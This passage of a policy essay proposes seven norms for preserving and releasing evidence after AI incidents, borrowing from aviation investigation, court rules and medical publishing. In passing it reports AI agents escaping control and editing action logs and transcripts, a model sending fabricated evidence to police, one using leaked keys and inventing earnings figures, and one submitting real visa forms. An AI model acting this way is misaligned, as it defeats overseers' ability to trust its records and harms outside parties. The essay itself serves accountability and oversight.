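The EU's AI Act covers a different range of harms, but it is uncertain how it applies to escaped agents. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. The Act defines serious incidents by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights or serious damage to property, and the attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidelines also include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding.

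A report can be insufficient because it is short, early or missing a required detail, so the AI Office's dissatisfaction does not by itself show that OpenAI misled anyone.

American agencies have moved towards a broader definition. In October 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and those actions compromise the measures its operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, which existing laws mostly leave out, and gives developers ways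 to share reports with the three agencies.

The Medicare breach fits this definition fairly well, but the false police tip is a harder case. Anthropic had not told its model not to submit forms, so one could argue that the model broke no control. But sending invented evidence to murder investigators was arguably so far from the purpose of the exercise that the missing instruction should not matter. If companies settle such questions for themselves, counts of control incidents will depend partly on how thoroughly each company wrote its instructions.

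The guidance is also unusually specific about records. It recommends that developers preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, look for root causes and write a report afterwards. Tamper-resistant logs would have helped at OpenAI, where agents had altered some of the transcripts. Better records would also make it easier to correct a wrong first account, because investigators could check the evidence rather than rely on someone's summary.

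Hoefer notes that a candid internal report listing what engineers knew and when is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Companies may respond by writing less down or by having lawyers control what staff write. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process for this. The published practices are still voluntary, so a company worried about lawsuits can decline to follow them.

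### OpenAI's own deadlines

OpenAI adopted a public disclosure policy in September 2026, when no law required one. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case of misaligned behaviour, which safety staff then place on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12; larger investigations take longer. The company may issue a notice before it finishes investigating, but security concerns and legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

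*Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". OpenAI published a policy and reports of six incidents. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, used one to look for companies' earnings figures, and made up the figures when it could not find them. Such reports are useful because no law clearly required them and no reporter had forced OpenAI to release them. However, some of the incidents were old, with the earliest dating from the previous October.

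The policy sets firm public disclosure deadlines for the simpler cases. The slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, where outsiders are most likely to have been harmed. The Medicare breach would probably fall on that track. When OpenAI announced the policy on 16 September, it had already emailed Services Australia, but it did not include the breach among the six incidents it published. The omission was defensible because the agency had confirmed the vulnerability only the day before.

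Kwon's later promise to notify affected parties immediately partly fills this gap. Neither commitment lets an outsider decide which track a case belongs on, or appeal if OpenAI decides not to publish it. Kwon also told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, which would take some of those decisions away from the company.

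## Norms for releasing evidence, and the objections to them

Deadlines for reporting an incident do not determine what evidence a company has to keep, how it may choose what to show, or who can check it. Air-accident investigators, courts and medical researchers have dealt with these questions for decades. Their practices suggest seven norms that companies, police, plaintiffs and journalists could follow when they release evidence after an AI incident.

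### 1. Preserve the full record at once

After an accident, a US airline must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and related documents until the NTSB takes custody of them. But some evidence is lost before anyone secures it. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in mid-air. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and recorded over the emergency because nobody switched it off in time after the landing. Congress has since required recorders that store 25 hours.

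Ezell and colleagues recommend that AI developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and the software around it. Developers would keep these logs for an initial period and extend it if someone needed to investigate. The initial period would be longer for riskier uses, such as helping people with financial decisions. Developers would also record every change to the system. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together caused the problem. An investigator would need a list of the changes to test that explanation.

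A company can also update a model without telling anyone, and outsiders may then be unable to reproduce what the earlier version did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that investigators still lack a good way to verify which version was running. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to also preserve the organisational background, including who approved a change and what safeguards were in place.

The preserved copy has to be kept where the AI system cannot access it. According to METR, agents edited some action logs that they could access during the Hugging Face attack. They failed to alter the transcripts this way only because the transcripts came from another source. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

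This norm would have helped the families in the Key Largo crash. If Tesla had been required to preserve the crash data the car uploaded and tell the police it existed, the plaintiffs would not have needed a hacker to prove that Tesla had received it.

Privacy is a serious objection, because a complete log of what people tell a chatbot contains secrets that thieves, police and opposing lawyers may want. Removing names only partly solves this, since researchers have sometimes identified people in supposedly anonymous data. A better compromise is to keep ordinary logs only briefly, but preserve the relevant ones as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

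That compromise fails when detection is slow. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip. If the company's 30-day default for customer data had applied to the test logs, they would have been deleted by then. Companies that want to store less therefore need to detect incidents faster. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict rules on which customers are eligible for agreements under which a company stores none of their data.

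### 2. State the selection rule and the coverage

Reports of medical trials usually include a chart showing how many patients the researchers considered, how many they excluded and why, and how many dropped out. Readers can then see which patients the result leaves out. Someone releasing AI transcripts could do much the same in two sentences that give the dates and search terms used and estimate how much of the relevant activity the matches cover.

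In the Raine case, OpenAI would have had to explain what it counted as directing Adam to seek help, which messages it had searched, and how many of them revealed suicidal thoughts. The family's lawyers would have had to say how many of ChatGPT's replies they had read and why they quoted the ones they did.

Even if a company states the rule it used to select evidence, it may have read the record first and chosen a rule that suits it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample drawn by any one sensible rule looks reassuring 90% of the time if the system was not at fault, and 20% of the time if it was. A reassuring sample then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 to 1 in the system's favour. But suppose the company tries ten such rules, publishes the most reassuring sample, and accurately states the rule that produced it. If the ten samples are independent, a company whose system was at fault will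 find at least one reassuring sample 89% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1. Real search rules overlap, so the drop would usually be smaller.

The company can largely answer this objection by writing down the rule before anyone reads the transcripts, or by letting an outsider choose it. It could also publish a small random sample alongside the selected one.

Publishing exact search terms could show attackers what the company's monitoring looks for. The company can describe the rule in general terms to the public and give the details to an investigator. Estimating coverage is harder because it usually requires a second record of the same events, such as the agents' message board at OpenAI. Where no such record exists, stating "coverage unknown" still helps readers, who might otherwise assume they are seeing nearly everything.

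### 3. Publish the instrument's limits beside the recording

Accredited laboratories report the uncertainty of a measurement when it affects what the result means. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, US federal judges can consider a scientific technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether a jury may hear evidence based on it. But when police or companies release a video, they rarely say how well the camera records a dark street.

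When the Tempe police released the Uber clip, they could have warned viewers that a driver might have seen more than the camera recorded. After their sight test the next night, they could have added how much further away an officer had seen Elaine Herzberg's stand-in than the clip suggested.

People with an interest in dismissing a recording could abuse this norm. A company whose taxi hits someone in clear view could warn that cameras distort distance, which is true of almost any footage. A useful warning therefore has to be specific enough for others to check, and should include the direction of the error. An underexposed video makes a pedestrian look harder to see than she was, so it can't support a claim that the driver saw even less than the video shows.

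Viewers may also ignore the warning. In the slow-motion experiments, also showing people the normal-speed version reduced their bias but didn't eliminate it, and a line of text might reduce it less. Nobody seems to have tested such warnings on footage of AI incidents.

Reasoning traces need a similar note. *Model Incrimination* describes a method in which researchers first read a model's reasoning for possible explanations of its behaviour, then change the model's environment to test them. They practised on six simulated settings in which models behaved worryingly. Because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they looked for separate experiments that supported the same explanation. A company that publishes a trace before running such tests could add a sentence saying that it has not run them.

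That sentence would sometimes protect the company. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that when researchers have investigated alarming behaviour by models, they have largely found benign explanations. A critic who publishes a transcript without investigating the behaviour can therefore mislead people as easily as a developer who publishes an untested excuse. In the case of Anthropic's intrusions, however, testing weakened the innocent explanation.

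### 4. Let others add what an excerpt leaves out

Under Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, when a party presents part of a statement in court, the other side may require the introduction of any other part that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". The jury hears the added part immediately, without waiting for the other side's turn. Since December 2023, the rule has also covered unrecorded oral statements, and the other side can use it even if the missing part would normally be inadmissible hearsay.

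The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). John Rainey, whose wife had died in the crash of a Navy training plane, had written a long letter about the possible causes. The defence had him confirm passages that suggested pilot error, but the trial judge stopped Rainey's own lawyer from asking about his main conclusion, that the engine had lost power. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have heard that conclusion.

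Walter Huang's Tesla crash illustrates what this norm could do outside court. As soon as the NTSB had the times from the log, it could have added them to Tesla's statement about the warnings Huang had received, without saying anything about the cause of the crash.

Outside court, however, no judge decides what fairness requires. A company could answer every damaging excerpt with a hundred pages of "context", and its critics could do the same. Only someone who has the full record can supply what an excerpt leaves out, so the norm would not help the estate of Suzanne Adams, which says it lacks her son's last conversations with ChatGPT.

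Limiting how much context is added deals with some of this. The person adding it would have to identify a specific false impression and supply only what corrects it. An investigator or regulator with the full record could do this for both sides. Journalists can also apply the norm without anyone's permission, by asking for what came just before and after a clip and reporting any refusal. If a reporter had asked Cruise for the next 30 seconds of its video, Cruise could have misled the reporter only by refusing or lying.

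### 5. Give an independent investigator the record

The NTSB has a small staff and investigates many kinds of machine, so it needs help from the companies that build and run them. Under its party system, it invites organisations whose products, staff or operations were involved in an accident to supply technical experts, who work in groups led by NTSB investigators. A party may not use lawyers or insurers as its representatives, and may not release information from the investigation without permission. The parties help to gather facts and can propose conclusions, but do not take part in the NTSB's analysis or its decision on the probable cause.

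Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international treaty on aviation, sets similar rules between countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final report within a year. They aim to prevent accidents and leave blame and liability to others.

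No treaty comparable to Annex 13 covers AI incidents. If Annex 13 itself covered AI agents, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, with an American representative and OpenAI's engineers as advisers.

One well-known weakness of the party system is that the companies supplying the experts may also be sued over the accident. In 2000, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, called this an inherent conflict of interest and urged the NTSB to make more use of experts with no stake in the outcome. In 1980, for example, Boeing had studied overheating fuel tanks on a military version of its 747. The NTSB, which was investigating the 1996 fuel tank explosion on a TWA 747, did not receive that study until 1999. Another weakness is that injured people and bereaved families cannot be parties, so the manufacturer's engineers learn things months before they do.

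The main penalty for discussing an investigation without permission is also weak. The NTSB can remove a company as a party, but the company is then free to say what it likes, as Tesla was in 2018. When Boeing discussed the 737 panel investigation with reporters in 2024, the NTSB let it remain a party but cut off its access to investigative information. Losing access is a harsher penalty, but it also gives the company less reason to help.

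### What an AI investigator would need

In July 2026 METR proposed how outsiders could investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or have the environments needed to reconstruct what happened
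- interview staff
- search the training data for similar behaviour

The most thorough investigations would also remove parts of the training data to test whether the behaviour depended on them. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones in the meantime to establish basic facts.

METR got much less than this when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have set its own scope and examined what the agents did in OpenAI's systems on 19 July. It could also have examined OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them, which were outside METR's remit.

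Deep access creates a security risk. Someone who steals a leading model could use it without any of the developer's safeguards, and each outside investigator gives thieves another possible target. In August 2026, METR itself disclosed two notable security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

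Investigators can reduce this risk by examining the model at the company's site. Ezell and colleagues suggest either this or a special interface that lets investigators examine a model without being able to copy it. An outside body could still take custody of the logs, and of digital fingerprints that identify the exact model. But the company would control the building, so investigators would need a legal right to enter it and to return.

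A rule that keeps companies quiet during an investigation also leaves the public with less information. The NTSB took 20 months to adopt its report on the Uber crash, and if everyone involved had said nothing until then, people would have had even less to check rumours against. The rule is easier to defend if it covers only claims about cause and blame, and if the investigator publishes the basic facts early, as is meant to happen with the 30-day report under Annex 13.

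### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, AI companies began to let outside assessors work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors who see only a finished model, shortly before its release, could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on things that testing the finished model cannot reveal, such as whether the company monitors every copy it runs. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded assessor, but the attack is a strong example in the argument's favour.

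In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It wanted outsiders to examine that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace.

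*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

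These terms are clearly better than the veto Anthropic held over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, but a veto can influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it.

Other assessors may have weaker rights. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what assessors could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for assessors to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by newer evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts that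 protect confidential information.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

The companies fear that assessors will take their secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, they discussed having employees watch the assessors at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Watching the assessors could discourage staff from speaking frankly to them. Barring simultaneous work is a reasonable precaution, but it would make comparisons harder, because no assessor could examine two companies' monitoring side by side.

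Access also does not guarantee sound conclusions. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that the science of how humans could lose control of AI is too immature for anyone to "verify" safety the way an accountant verifies a balance sheet. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, so they cannot develop safety standards from judgments whose basis nobody else can see.

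Cotra's argument implies a limit to what embedded assessors can achieve. METR said that another evaluator might have drawn a noticeably different conclusion from the material in its November assessment. If experts agreed on how to interpret such evidence, the public could reasonably rely on a trusted few who had seen it. Because they may not, other researchers need to see as much of the evidence as possible to find out where they disagree.

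### 6. Publish a redaction statement and a public docket

When a US federal agency releases a document under the Freedom of Information Act, it must generally mark how much it removed and under which legal exemption. If someone sues for the rest, the court can require an itemised list of what the agency is withholding and why. METR's redaction statements are a simpler form of this disclosure. The statement on its Hugging Face report, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted, comes before the findings, so readers know about the gaps before they form an opinion.

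A docket is a public file of the evidence behind a report. An NTSB docket typically includes factual reports, photographs and interview records, which let readers dispute the agency's conclusions. Rafaela Vasquez's lawyers, for example, used the investigators' figures to argue that she had less time to react than the police had said.

Readers of Anthropic's August risk report could have learned from a redaction statement that the missing examples affected how much confidence they should have in the company's monitoring, even if the statement described none of them.

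Trade secrets can limit how much a redaction statement helps. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. The most important evidence may therefore be the hardest to publish, and without it the public cannot check the conclusion, even if the statement discloses that important evidence is missing. A company that writes its own statement also has a reason to call the missing material unimportant.

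An outside assessor can address the second problem by writing the statement, as METR does. The first is harder, but trade secrets often lose their value over time. A company could set a date for releasing or reviewing each redacted passage, so that a training detail worth hiding from competitors today does not stay secret for a decade. Some material, such as instructions for making weapons, should stay secret for as long as it is dangerous.

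The treatment of cockpit recordings may be the best example to follow for protecting privacy. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from releasing the audio, which may include a pilot's last words, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. A group that can include experts from the parties to the investigation listens to the recording and prepares the transcript, marking where it has left out irrelevant conversation.

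A chatbot conversation is already text, so a transcript would offer a dead user no extra protection. An independent reader could provide the equivalent protection by going through the whole history, publishing the relevant passages, and stating how many messages were left out at each gap. The reader could paraphrase intimate details about the user's friends and family. In a case like Adam Raine's, this would give the public a better basis for judgment than either side's quotations, while keeping most of his messages private.

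This approach also has drawbacks in aviation. A cockpit transcript does not convey a pilot's tone of voice, and someone has to decide which remarks are relevant. Annex 13 lets a country's authorities release protected recordings if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. A similar exception for chat logs would help when people dispute the independent reader's choices.

### 7. Date and keep every correction

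The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells journals that correct an article to publish a notice listing what changed and when, and to archive earlier versions. A reader who relied on the first version can then find out what was wrong with it. Many web pages have no such history, and a company can replace a false sentence without leaving any sign that it was there.

If Cruise had followed this norm, it would have attached a dated correction to its "complete stop" statement on the morning after the crash. Its leaders feared that editing the statement would damage their credibility. Correcting mistakes openly does carry that risk, and companies that never correct anything may look more reliable than companies that do. But if corrections stay on the page, reporters and regulators can compare them with later findings and learn which companies catch their own mistakes.

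A larger fear for companies is that a correction will be used as evidence in court. It can establish that the first statement was false and help to show when the company found out. Candid internal reports carry the same risk.

### When candour becomes evidence

Aviation has two partial answers to this fear. In the US, people who sue for damages can't use the NTSB's report as evidence, although they can use the investigators' factual findings. Since 1976, NASA has also collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

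AI developers could get similar protection for reports of near misses. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, recommends that reporting schemes cover near misses and encourage people to report early and candidly, according to Hoefer. In one recent case, an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The government processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself. Punishing a company for such a report would probably discourage others from reporting.

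Protection is harder to justify when someone has been hurt. The injured person needs the logs, and often the internal messages too. In the Cruise case, those messages showed that staff had discussed the dragging on the morning they briefed regulators. A law that protected everything a company wrote after an accident would have hidden them. A safer law would protect the analysis a company prepares for investigators and leave the original record available to courts.

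This line is not always clear, because an engineer's first message about an accident may be both record and analysis. A company that expects a large lawsuit may also prefer to have its lawyers control every document, whatever protection the law offers. For serious accidents, penalties for misleading omissions may therefore work better than promises of leniency. Cruise faced such a penalty when it lost its permits, partly because of what it had failed to tell California's DMV.

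The right balance between confidentiality and disclosure depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat the design of a reporting system as a set of institutional choices. A system meant to help engineers learn can promise them more confidentiality than one meant to hold companies to account. If a single agency tries to do both, companies may tell it very little.

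### What is binding, voluntary and untested

Most of these norms bind someone already, but seldom the people who release evidence about AI systems.

| Norm | Where a rule already applies | Status for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the record | US air accidents; US lawsuits, once a party should expect one | Mostly voluntary, under the federal guidance of October 2026 |
| 2. State selection and coverage | Medical journals, as a professional standard | Voluntary; METR did it for the Hugging Face transcripts |
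| 3. Publish the instrument's limits | Accredited laboratories; scientific evidence in US federal courts | Untested for public releases |
| 4. Let others add context | US federal courts | Applies to excerpts used in those courts; untested elsewhere |
| 5. Independent investigator | Air accidents, and other transport accidents that the NTSB investigates | In force for some car crashes; otherwise mostly voluntary |
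| 6. Redaction statement and docket | US federal agencies; NTSB investigations | Voluntary; METR publishes statements, but no public docket exists for AI agents |
| 7. Date and keep corrections | Medical journals, as a professional standard | Voluntary and uneven |

Even the binding rules have gaps. US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. But a judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the data before telling the jury to assume it was unfavourable to that party. A company that loses its logs through carelessness faces milder measures.

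*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would replace some of the voluntary arrangements with a legal duty. It groups the development of the most capable AI with civil nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, as sectors whose failures could threaten national security. Such a law could give investigators powers that no company could withdraw. But it would take time to pass, and might cover only the most dangerous incidents, leaving out a false tip to the police or a harmful conversation with a chatbot.

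Companies, police and lawyers could adopt some of the norms before a law requires them. They can explain how they chose an excerpt, warn that a camera records poorly in the dark, and date a correction. These steps take little effort and rarely expose anyone's private life or trade secrets. Preserving everything and giving outside investigators access are much more burdensome, and companies have better reasons to negotiate over the terms.
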